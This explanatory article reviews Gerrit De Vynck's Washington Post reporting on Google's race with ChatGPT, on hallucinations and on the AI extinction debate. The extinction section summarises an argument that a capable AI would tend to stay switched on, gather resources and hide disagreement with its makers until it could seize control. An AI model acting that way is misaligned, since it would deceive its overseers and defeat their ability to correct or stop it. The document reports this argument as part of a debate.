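# Gerrit De Vynck's Washington Post reporting on Google, AI companies and the AI extinction debate

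## Who is Gerrit De Vynck, and what was his job at The Washington Post?

Gerrit De Vynck is a technology reporter who covered Google for Bloomberg News and then covered Google and artificial intelligence for *The Washington Post* from San Francisco. He was at the Post as AI went from a research subject inside a few large companies to a product in everyday use. From 2022 on, he wrote about Google's attempt to keep up with OpenAI and about the money and lobbying behind the new AI companies. He also covered the dispute over existential risk, the possibility that AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future.

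De Vynck is a news reporter, not a columnist, so his articles rarely show what he believes. They show which events he thought worth reporting, whom he interviewed and how he arranged their arguments. Much of the Post's AI coverage was written by several reporters, or by his colleagues alone.

### From Bloomberg to the Post

De Vynck reported on companies before he covered AI. *Fortune* republished many of his Bloomberg articles, and its author page, *Gerrit De Vynck*, gives a fair sample. The latest fifteen run from April 2019 to 29 October 2020. Thirteen concern Google, its parent company Alphabet or its video site YouTube, and none of the fifteen headlines mentions AI. Some are business news, such as a 6 percent rise in Alphabet's shares after advertising recovered. Several are about Google's relations with its staff. In August 2019 employees demanded that the company not work for US border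 agencies. That November Google dismissed four people for what it described as breaches of data security, and critics called the dismissals retaliation for protest. From March 2020 the pandemic becomes the main subject, with articles on a coronavirus testing website, location data from Google Maps and the contact-tracing tool that Google built with Apple.

The Washington Post announced De Vynck's hiring in mid-December 2020. On its *Public Relations* page, the paper described him as "our AI and algorithms reporter", with a focus on Google, Alphabet and "the power of algorithms". An algorithm is any procedure that a computer follows, but newspapers at the time mostly used the word for the systems that rank search results, pick the next video or set the price of a ride.

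Before De Vynck's appointment, the Post had given the same title to Greg Bensinger, whom it hired from *The Wall Street Journal* in February 2019. Chris Roush, a former journalism dean, reprinted the editors' announcement on the trade site Talking Biz News in *Washington Post hires WSJ reporter Bensinger* (Roush, 2019). The editors wanted Bensinger to cover how Google and other powerful companies use AI and algorithms to influence what people buy, where they live and with whom they work. Bensinger later left for the opinion section of *The New York Times*. In its announcement, which Talking Biz News also carried, the Times highlighted his stories on Uber's handling of passenger safety, game-like systems in Amazon warehouses and people who try to live without Google. The beat centered on Google but already extended to other companies.

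The Post's advertisement for the job also survives on Talking Biz News, with a deadline of 13 March but no year. It was probably for Bensinger's successor. The Post announced Bensinger's appointment two weeks before that date in 2019, so the advertisement is very unlikely to be from that spring. James Bennet, the Times editor who announced Bensinger's move there, left the Times in June 2020, so the vacancy must have opened before then. March 2020 fits both facts, and would put the advertisement nine months before the Post hired De Vynck.

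In the job posting, the Post's editors began with Alphabet, which they called "a behemoth in this space". They wanted penetrating coverage of its many divisions, its leaders' actions and the problems of its enormous workforce. They then asked for coverage of how other big Silicon Valley companies develop and deploy AI and algorithms. The central subjects would be competition, data collection, privacy and disinformation, along with "other concerns in the digital world". The reporter had to break news often and also produce "enterprise", the newsroom term for longer work that a reporter starts on his own initiative. The ideal candidate would already have sources inside Google, or a record of developing them at similar companies.

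De Vynck's Bloomberg work closely matched that description, including the labour disputes. It also suggests that when AI became a bigger subject, he brought to it the contacts and habits of a corporate reporter, who usually asks who decided something, who objected and how it will affect revenue. A reporter with a background in science journalism might have started with how the systems work and how well they do on tests.

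The job also took him beyond Google early on. By July 2021 he was writing in the Post about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target without a human decision each time. That article dealt with how much control people keep over such machines in war. Two years later he was reporting on a much larger version of that question, in the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction.

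### Language models, chatbots and the release of ChatGPT

Large language models changed his beat. These systems are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a given stretch. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". During training, the software compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability.

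Repeating this exercise over an enormous body of text teaches the model grammar, many facts and the conventions of most kinds of writing, because all of them help with the prediction. To produce text, the model uses the same prediction step to pick a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the result.

A chatbot is a program that lets people converse with a language model. Given a question, a raw language model may simply continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Nothing in this basic procedure checks whether a sentence is true. A false statement can be just as probable as a true one, and the chatbot then presents it as fact in the same confident tone. Such a statement is usually called a hallucination.

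OpenAI, a San Francisco company with Microsoft as its chief backer, released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, to the public on 30 November 2022. It made generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request, familiar to people who had never followed the field. The underlying ideas were several years old, and many of them came from Google, whose researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google had shown its own conversational language model, LaMDA, in 2021, but had not released a chatbot based on it to the general public.

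This was a major business story for a reporter covering Google. The company earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results. A chatbot answers a question directly instead of listing pages to visit. If enough people came to prefer that, they would search less, and advertisers would have less reason to pay Google. Another company's product was therefore the most important development on De Vynck's beat, and Google soon rushed to respond.

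To explain that contest, he had to explain language models, OpenAI's finances and Microsoft's interest in them, and soon the warnings of people who thought the technology could lead to catastrophe. The advertisement had put Alphabet first and other companies' AI second, but after November 2022 nobody could cover Alphabet without also covering other companies' AI.

### A desk that shared the subject

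De Vynck was never the only Post reporter covering AI. The Post had assigned Drew Harwell to AI and big data in December 2017, more than a year before Bensinger's appointment (Roush, 2017, *Washington Post taps Harwell to cover AI and big data*). De Vynck's desk then grew quickly. In May 2021 Will Oremus joined as technology news analysis writer, a new role that the editors described as part of a "significant expansion" (Roush, 2021, *Washington Post hires Oremus as tech news analysis reporter*). Two weeks later Cat Zakrzewski, who had led the Post's technology policy newsletter, became a policy reporter on the same team (Roush, 2021, *Washington Post names Zakrzewski its tech policy reporter*). Roush noted that she later moved on to cover how technology billionaires were shaping the new Trump administration.

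The editors divided some of the work by company and some by theme. Caroline O'Donovan took Amazon and Microsoft in May 2022, according to the announcement reprinted in *Washington Post hires O'Donovan to cover Amazon, Microsoft* (Roush, 2022). Naomi Nix covered Meta and other social media companies. Nitasha Tiku, who had joined from *Wired* in 2019, wrote about the culture of Silicon Valley, both its leaders and the people affected by their wealth and power, according to *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026). At *Wired* she had written a cover story on turmoil inside Google, based on interviews with dozens of current and former employees, so De Vynck was not the only person on the desk with deep sources at that company.

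ChatGPT was relevant to all these reporters' beats. An article about Microsoft adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine nominally fell to O'Donovan because it involved Microsoft, to De Vynck because it involved Google, and to Zakrzewski once a regulator took an interest. A story about engineers who feared or revered their own software suited Tiku's beat. The Post's reporters shared some bylines and divided other stories between them. In October 2025, the paper added another AI reporter, Kevin Schaul, who had worked mainly on graphics and uses data and code to examine how AI systems work, according to *Schaul now covering AI for Washington Post* (Roush, 2025).

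Anyone judging one reporter's work therefore has to check the byline on each article. Tiku wrote the Post's most famous AI story from inside Google, the June 2022 account of an engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, but readers who remember that De Vynck covered Google can easily credit it to him.

Readers can't tell from a joint byline who found a document, interviewed a critic or wrote the opening, so they can only attribute the choice of sources and emphasis to the whole group. A sole byline is fair evidence that De Vynck made those choices himself, though an editor will have influenced them too. He had also shared bylines before he joined the Post, on five of the fifteen Bloomberg articles on Fortune's page.

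Headlines need the same care, since editors usually write them. Other newspapers also reprint syndicated Post articles, sometimes shortened or under a different headline. A headline in a regional paper may therefore be neither De Vynck's nor the Post's, and a reprint may omit a critic who appeared in the original.

### The cuts of February 2026

On 4 February 2026 the Post broke up much of this desk. Executive editor Matt Murray and human resources head Wayne Connell announced on a call with all staff that the paper would close its sports department and books section and cut jobs in every part of the newsroom. Columbia Journalism Review's *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026) drew on a recording of the call.

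Estimates of the job losses rose over the following days. Two days after the call, Columbia Journalism Review's *What the Post Cuts Will Do* (2026) put them at about 300 journalists, a third of the newsroom. The technology news site GeekWire, citing *The New York Times*, reported more than 300 of roughly 800, which is closer to two fifths. By 16 February, Columbia Journalism Review's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) put the losses at nearly half, more than the Post had first acknowledged.

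The technology desk lost many of its writers. One was the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who wrote on LinkedIn that the Post had cut most of its San Francisco bureau, according to GeekWire. Tiku and O'Donovan also lost their jobs. O'Donovan's departure left the Post, which is owned by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, without its Amazon correspondent. The layoffs also included Nix (Roush, *Tech reporter Nix among the Washington Post layoffs*, 2026); Joseph Menn, who covered hacking and surveillance (*Tech reporter Menn among the Washington Post layoffs*, 2026); and Heather Kelly, who wrote from San Francisco about technology in family life and personal finance (Roush, *Tech reporter Kelly among Washington Post layoffs*, 2026).

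The Post also lost editors. Evelyn Larrubia, who had led a team of reporters investigating the influence of money and technology, left the paper, as Roush (2026) reports in *Larrubia, biz and tech investigations editor, departs Washington Post*. Such teams do the slow work that beat reporters seldom have time for.

These choices seemed at odds with Murray's strategy. On the day of the cuts, he named technology as one of the areas the Post would focus on, as Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Laid Off One Third of Its Staff* (2026) pointed out. He also listed science, health and climate, but the health and climate teams lost most of their people, by Columbia Journalism Review's count.

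Murray explained to staff that the company had lost too much money for too long, and wrote that traffic from online search had fallen by nearly half in three years, partly because of generative AI, according to GeekWire. A Post employee told Columbia Journalism Review that AI summaries had caused heavy traffic losses at every publication, but that the Post had made things worse with failed AI products of its own. Other staff blamed Bezos, whose decision in 2024 to block the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris had led to more than 250,000 cancelled subscriptions within days. Generative AI was thus one cause among several, and some of the products the Post's technology reporters had covered were drawing readers away from the paper.

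No dated source shows whether De Vynck kept his job after the cuts. HumanX's undated conference speaker page, *Gerrit De Vynck*, lists him at the Post beside an advertisement for the March 2027 event. But its biography is identical to the one under the heading of HumanX's 2025 impact report, so it may predate the cuts.

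## How did he report Google's race to catch up with ChatGPT, and its mistakes?

In 2023 De Vynck and his co-writers repeatedly explained Google's trouble in the same way. Its researchers had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT, but its managers had kept it from the public, then hurried to release it after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The company still depended on advertising beside search results, a business that chatbots threatened.

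### Why Google had waited

De Vynck, Tiku and Oremus had already given most of this explanation in late January 2023, in an article that drew on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, some of them anonymous. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted it as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Their main finding was that ChatGPT's success had created pressure inside both companies to release products faster, possibly at the expense of safety. Meta employees were circulating memos asking for quicker approvals. Google had issued a "code red" over AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harm, a detail the reporters credited to *The New York Times*.

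Earlier embarrassments had made the large companies wary. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users got it to write racist messages. Meta took down Galactica, which summarised scientific research, after three days. Google was also wary because a single direct answer leaves less room for advertisements, and the company might be liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarised. A former Google researcher told the reporters that the company did not want the responsibility of giving one authoritative answer.

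Much of this account of motives rests on unnamed employees, who described years of memos proposing a chat function for search, and frustration that fear of bad publicity kept the best technology out of products. The outline of events does not depend on them. Until 2023 the public could use only a limited version of LaMDA, which Google released in an app in August 2022. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* also attributed the caution to fear for Google's reputation and its search advertising. One of its sources, the former Google product manager Gaurav Nemade, spoke on the record about the company's difficulty in deciding how much risk to take.

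Some named critics doubted that Google had held back out of caution. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until her dismissal in a dispute over a paper criticising large language models, told the reporters that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and later left for a start-up, told the Post that May that Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue. If they are right, competition was weakening a commercial habit more than a safety policy. The January article opens with the threat to safety and gives Gebru's explanation only near the end.

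Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the reporters that OpenAI's advantage came from two years of public use, in which people rated the model's answers and OpenAI used the ratings to improve it. He said OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's.

### The telescope error and the share price

Google announced Bard in a blog post on Monday 6 February 2023. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the next day, and Google demonstrated Bard in France on Wednesday. In *AI arms race kicks off as Google, Microsoft make dueling announcements*, De Vynck described Monday's post as an apparent attempt to get ahead of Microsoft. The post included a sample answer in which Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken it. Microsoft was already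 giving selected users access to its chatbot, while only Google's paid contractors were testing Bard.

Alphabet's shares fell 8 percent on Wednesday morning, according to this article. In March, De Vynck and Tiku put the fall at 7 percent without giving a time of day, so the two figures may describe different moments. De Vynck wrote only that the mistake and the lack of outside testing had "potentially contributed" to investors' worries, and he also mentioned how much Microsoft had impressed them. Neither percentage therefore measures only the effect of the wrong answer about a telescope.

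### The Bard launch

Google opened Bard to people who signed up in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. *Google’s catch-up game on AI continues with Bard launch*, by De Vynck and Tiku, cited anonymous people familiar with internal discussions to report that some employees thought the company had dropped the ball, and that some blamed its worries about reputation. The named source on earlier plans for LaMDA, the model behind Bard, was Blake Lemoine, the dismissed engineer, who said that in fall 2021 Google had not yet decided which product would get the model first.

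Employees were also confused about what Bard was for. In February Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of search, had shown Bard answering the kind of questions people type into a search engine. An executive then told a staff meeting that Bard was not a search tool, and Sissie Hsiao, a vice president working on Bard, called it "complementary to search". Each of Bard's answers had a button under it that led to ordinary search. Google depends on search advertising, which makes its hesitation to present Bard as a search tool easier to understand.

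Google also capped the length of conversations with Bard, because Microsoft's chatbot had turned combative in long ones, and switched off Bard's ability to write computer code. The demonstration for reporters deliberately included a mistake, an invented scientific name for a houseplant.

Eli Collins, another vice president, denied that Google was reacting to ChatGPT, saying the company was "pretty much marching down that path that we were on". But elsewhere in the article, De Vynck and Tiku called Google's response incoherent at times and apparently rushed. Collins had a point, because the limited release of LaMDA came before ChatGPT, and Lemoine had told the Post that Google planned a full release by the end of 2022.

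However, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, which the Post published in May 2023, reported that Google had changed its pace and its rules. Surviving copies have no byline, so De Vynck's part in it is uncertain. The article drew on 11 current and former employees, most of them anonymous. At a meeting in February, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had told his researchers to hold back papers until their work had become products. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he said OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers. Google also made it easier to release experimental tools to small groups, and merged Dean's research division with DeepMind to speed up its work. Some staff welcomed the new publication policy, but others feared that rivals would publish their discoveries first, or that managers could use the extra approvals to bury critical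 research. These changes are hard to reconcile with Collins's claim that interest in ChatGPT would not influence Google's plans.

Google later recovered much of its position. Early in 2026, its Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with 57 points to 53 for Anthropic's best model, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that compiles the index, has since revised it. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for second place, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lead was changing hands and Google was among the contenders, which fits Riedl's judgment in January 2023 better than investors' fears a few weeks later.

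### Hallucinations and the MIT method

The telescope error was an example of a general weakness that De Vynck (2023) examined on 30 May in *ChatGPT 'hallucinates.' Some researchers worry it isn't fixable*, which Data Center Knowledge carried in full. He opened with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which researchers asked two copies of ChatGPT where one of the institute's professors was born. One answered Spain and the other Cuba. When the researchers had them compare answers, the copy that had answered Spain switched to Cuba, which was correct.

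The initial disagreement comes from next-word prediction. Asked where a little-known professor was born, a model may give several countries about the same probability but still answer with one. Yilun Du, one of the MIT researchers, told De Vynck that language models are "not trained to tell people they don't know what they're doing".

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and is told to use them to update its own. The researchers repeat this step, and the copies usually settle on one answer. In one example, the question was how many gems were in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225, and the other gave the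 correct total, 595. After receiving the second copy's solution, the first corrected its count of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 after another round.

Most of the tests used three copies and two rounds. The researchers compared debate with a single answer, a single copy that reviewed its own answer, and, where they could count votes, the majority answer of several copies. The figures are percentages.

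| Test | Single answer | Self-review | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Facts in biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest every time, but some margins are uncertain. In grade-school math, a majority vote achieved half the gain, and the error ranges for voting and debate overlap. The researchers also paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 math problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the pair solved 17.

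Debate works partly because copies of a model tend to disagree where the model is unsure. When asked directly, each copy expressed high confidence even in doubtful facts. De Vynck also reported on SelfCheckGPT, a Cambridge method that uses the same signal by asking one chatbot a question several times and flagging answers that vary. Du and colleagues saw some debates end in a shared wrong answer, which the copies then confidently affirmed, and about a quarter of the biographical facts were still wrong after debate. Debate also takes more computation, since three copies and two rounds mean generating at least six answers instead of one. De Vynck presented debate as a potential breakthrough and did not mention the extra computation, the false agreements or the size of the gains.

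### Is the problem inherent?

De Vynck wrote that most researchers considered hallucination inherent in large language models because of their design, a stronger claim than the headline's "some researchers worry". He quoted a handful of experts in support but cited no survey. The experts also differed. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that whether anyone could solve the problem was a matter of intense debate, while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected improvement but no complete cure. That August, the linguist Emily Bender said in Fortune (2023) that the problem was not fixable.

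Later evidence suggests that "inherent" covered two problems. A model may lack a fact, and it may then guess instead of saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers at OpenAI argued that ordinary training and testing reward the guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), a business researcher pointed to a commercial incentive too, arguing that accuracy costs money and helpfulness wins users.

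Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test penalises wrong answers. The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it fails to answer correctly. In fall 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on the previous version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for an earlier OpenAI model.

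All of these are large language models, so next-word prediction alone cannot explain a high rate of guessing. But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model could reach zero by declining every question. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, the most of any model on the test, but its net score was 46, below Gemini 4 Carbon's 54. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description implies, Fable 5.1 answered about 22 percent of all questions wrong and Carbon about 5 percent.

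Hinton's forecast has held up, since no model could answer every question on the test and even Argon sometimes guessed wrong. The claim that chatbots' design makes them invent answers instead of admitting ignorance has held up less well. Du, who blamed training in the same article, was closer to what later tests found.

### Products that Google launched and pulled back

On 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini, formerly Bard, from making images of people. Users had asked for a portrait of an American Founding Father and received pictures of a Black man, an Asian man and a Native American man in colonial dress. Elon Musk and others accused Google of bias against white people. The Washington Post (2024) reported that nobody knew how common such results were. Before the shutdown, one of its reporters asked Gemini for images of an engineer, a teacher, a beautiful woman and several other subjects,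 and it produced white people.

Google declined to answer the Post's questions, so the article relied on Margaret Mitchell, another former leader of the company's Ethical AI team, for possible causes. She said Google might have been adding ethnic terms to users' requests without showing them, so that "portrait of a chef" became a request for an Indigenous chef. She said it might also have generated more images than it displayed and put those with darker skin at the top. The next day Google admitted that the tool would sometimes "overcompensate" in seeking a diverse range of people, according to the Associated Press article *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*. That fits Mitchell's suggestion that a deliberate correction went too far.

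Three months later, Google cut back AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, two weeks after releasing them widely in the United States. Some answers had told people to put glue on pizza and to drink urine to pass a kidney stone. The Post's article, which Indianapolis Business Journal reprinted, described a pattern of Google releasing AI products to great publicity and then retreating when they went wrong. Reprints of this article and the one on Gemini's images omit the bylines, so neither article is firm evidence of De Vynck's own judgment.

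De Vynck had described Google's safeguard against hallucination in search a year earlier, in his article on chatbots' false answers. The company ran an ordinary search in parallel and suppressed any AI answer that did not match the results. This check can catch a model's inventions, but it fails when the web pages themselves are wrong or joking. Google described this kind of failure in *AI Overviews*, its May 2024 explanation. It traced the pizza advice to sarcastic forum posts, and an answer about how many rocks to eat to a satirical article on the website of a geological software company, one of the few pages that addressed the question. Google limited its use of satire and forum posts, and restricted the answers on health.

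The company also complained of faked screenshots, and reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, and an answer can be false without breaking the policy. Google gave no error rate, but said AI Overviews were about as accurate as its older highlighted excerpts from websites.

The retreat did not last, and AI Overviews appeared on nearly 20 percent of Google searches in May 2025, up from 6 percent that January, according to data from the marketing firm Semrush in Communications of the ACM. But the pattern the Post had described in 2024 recurred in January 2026, when Google removed some health answers after *The Guardian* found that they gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. Slightly different searches still produced the same answers, according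 to eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026).

### Publishers' fear of losing readers

Even accurate answers could hurt publishers by giving readers less reason to visit the websites that supplied the information. De Vynck had raised this concern in February 2023, when Ross Hudgens, who runs a content marketing company, told him that Google would probably keep linking to websites because its business depended on clicks. In May 2024, Hudgens told De Vynck and Zakrzewski for *As Google AI search rolls out to more people* that he now expected publishers to lose at least 10 to 20 percent of their search traffic, and some much more. Platformer's *Google's broken link to the web* confirms their byline and quotes the article under a different headline.

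The two reporters focused the article on people whose income depended on search traffic, such as a food blogger who got about 40 percent of her visits from Google. They also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that search engine traffic would fall 25 percent by 2026. One of their cases, a reviewer of workout shoes who lost 96 percent of his Google traffic in 2023, is weak evidence. Google was then showing AI answers to only a small percentage of users, so something else must have caused most of the loss.

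Google had a lot to lose, since search brought in about 57 percent of its $80 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2024. A marketing researcher told the reporters that the company had largely kept AI answers out of searches that carry ads. When those searches did include AI answers, the answers appeared below the ads. Publishers had no such protection, though Pichai promised a "measured" rollout that would prioritize sending traffic to websites.

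Their fears proved well founded. Google search traffic to publishers fell 33 percent worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI search overhaul is great for Google and bad for everyone*. That figure isn't directly comparable with Gartner's forecast, which covered all search engines, and AI answers may not explain the whole fall. But the fall was still well above the low end of Hudgens's estimate, and the Post itself was among the publishers that lost search readers.

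## How did he report the dispute over whether AI could destroy humanity?

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned a congressional hearing that AI could do the world significant harm. That week, De Vynck's *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley* reported growing support among well-respected scientists for the once-fringe belief that machines might suddenly surpass human intelligence and destroy mankind. Many other researchers and engineers thought this was bad science. De Vynck presented both views and told readers who had funded some of the warnings and who might profit from them.

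### The arguments he reported

Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to speak more freely about the danger. He now expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, instead of the 30 to 100 he had once expected. He changed his mind after asking the latest models complex questions, which he thought they could answer only by understanding him, not just by predicting likely words. Nobody can check his forecast before 2028, the earliest date it gives. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, described a year of leaps in AI's autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research. Those advances make his older estimate look too long.

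Anthony Aguirre led the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies threats to human survival. He had helped organize an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training new AI models. The letter, as quoted by Good Morning America, warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". By the time De Vynck wrote, it had 27,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computer science's highest award. Altman had not signed. He agreed with parts of the letter but said it lacked "technical nuance", and he preferred to release AI early so that people could find its faults while it was still weak.

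On the other side, Sara Hooker, who directed the research lab of the AI start-up Cohere, told De Vynck that most technological risk builds up gradually from limitations that already exist. Engineers at the big technology companies, speaking anonymously, doubted that anyone needed to worry about an AI takeover "right now". A person could agree with them about the present and still accept Hinton's forecast.

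The harshest critics were four AI ethics researchers: Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. In a 2020 paper they had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that predict the next word well with no concept of what they are writing. They answered the pause letter with their own, in which they wrote that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from companies that exploit others today, gather power quickly and make society less equal.

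De Vynck reported Aguirre's prediction that machines able to reason better than people would try to take control of themselves, but not the reasoning behind it. Häggström (2024) sets out that reasoning in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible mind, so engineers can probably build a machine far better than people at the skills needed to take power, perhaps soon. The machine's intelligence would not determine its goal. Whatever the goal, the machine will be more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, gathers resources and hides any disagreement with its makers until it can win. It could therefore fight for control even if nobody programmed it to be hostile.

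Häggström, a mathematician who says he belongs mainly on the safety side, concedes that nobody has proved that a very capable AI would acquire dangerous goals. A sceptic can also dispute the timing, or agree with Hooker that problems would appear gradually. De Vynck gave readers little chance to weigh these points. He wrote of "evil AI" and "killer robots" in his own words, and referred twice to Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films. Those images suggest that the fear depends on machines becoming evil, which the argument does not require.

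### How he framed the two sides

De Vynck set present harms against future ones early in the article. He wrote that many researchers and engineers believe fears of killer AI "aren't rooted in good science." In the next sentence he wrote, without repeating the attribution, that the worry distracts from "very real problems" such as threats to privacy, copyright disputes and weapons that kill without human control, so a reader could easily take this for his own finding. Later he called the existential risks starker, but added that many would say they are less concrete and harder to quantify.

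The order of the quotations is more even. De Vynck first quotes Altman, who warns about disinformation and manipulation, and he quotes Hinton before any of the doubters. *The Spokesman-Review*'s reprint ends with Microsoft researchers from neither camp, who had claimed in March to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI as capable as a person, in OpenAI's GPT-4. They reported that the model could draw unicorns and explain how to stack eggs with other objects without breaking them, although it had learned only from text. The article closes with their admission that every definition of intelligence is open to dispute.

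De Vynck reported that Microsoft had spent billions on its partnership with OpenAI, and that sceptics thought it had much to gain if people believed the technology was more advanced than it was. He examined those warning about AI's dangers in the same way. Musk had funded the Future of Life Institute's early work on AI, and was starting his own AI company while calling for others to pause. The institute also had close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that aims to do the most good per dollar or hour and is popular with wealthy technology entrepreneurs.

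He applied this scrutiny unevenly. Hooker and the anonymous engineers also worked for companies that sold AI, but he did not raise the possibility that public fear of extinction could bring those companies stricter rules. He quoted Adam D'Angelo, who said people had "a variety of different motivations" for proposing a pause. De Vynck identified him as the chief executive of Quora, which was building its own AI model. At least in the reprint, he did not mention that D'Angelo sat on OpenAI's board. Six months later, that fact was central to *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023).

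Readers can use people's motives to decide which claims to check, but not to determine whether those claims are true. Even if Musk wanted time to catch up, the danger may still be real.

### What AI researchers thought

Hooker also said that among active researchers, "far more are centered on current risk than on existential risk." De Vynck gave no figures to support or contradict this.

A month earlier, a Post article had cited a 2022 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that human inability to control AI could end humanity. The median answer was 10 percent. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) reproduces the article without a byline, so its author is unconfirmed, though the subject suits Tiku's beat.

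The survey result is evidence against what many people would take Hooker's remark to mean, that hardly anyone in the field took the danger seriously. It does not refute the remark itself, because what people work on may not reflect what they think is likely. A researcher who spends every day improving translation software may still see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and another may work full-time on preventing a catastrophe he thinks improbable.

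The survey has weaknesses. The Post noted that AI Impacts had received money from four organizations linked to effective altruism, including the Future of Life Institute. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to respond. The question, as the Post described it, gave no time frame, so someone could answer 10 percent and still agree with De Vynck's anonymous engineers that a takeover was nothing to worry about yet.

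### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Aguirre responded to the ethics researchers' charge of distraction in De Vynck's article, saying that an AI that tries to take control is worth worrying about along with present-day problems. Hinton took a similar position elsewhere, in a remark that Häggström quotes. He called replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but said those needed urgent attention too.

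If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, articles about extinction leave less for bias, but they could also make people care more about AI in general, including the work of ethics researchers. Häggström describes two early attempts to test whether the two concerns compete in practice. One researcher tracked several signs of attention and funding after the open letters of spring 2023 and saw a substantial net increase for AI ethics over the rest of that year. Another ran an experiment in which people who had first read about existential risk became more supportive of work on present harms.

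Neither result is conclusive, as Häggström admits. Interest in all AI topics was rising in 2023, so the rise in interest in AI ethics may have been unrelated to talk of extinction. The studies also address only part of the complaint. Gebru and her co-authors objected to the power that AI companies were gathering, and a company could use predictions of apocalypse to make its products seem more powerful even while the public was growing more concerned about bias.

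Häggström found that demands that the other camp be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics researchers, though he had expected them from both camps. Safety researchers mostly complained of receiving them. De Vynck's article fits that pattern, since none of the alarmed people he quoted dismissed present harms.

### Blake Lemoine's place in the story

Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), not an article by De Vynck, made Blake Lemoine famous. Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organization and began testing in fall 2021 whether LaMDA used hateful or discriminatory language. When he talked to it about religion, it produced replies about its own rights and personhood, and he came to believe it was sentient. Two senior people at Google examined his evidence and rejected it. Lemoine also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative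 of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and later dismissed him.

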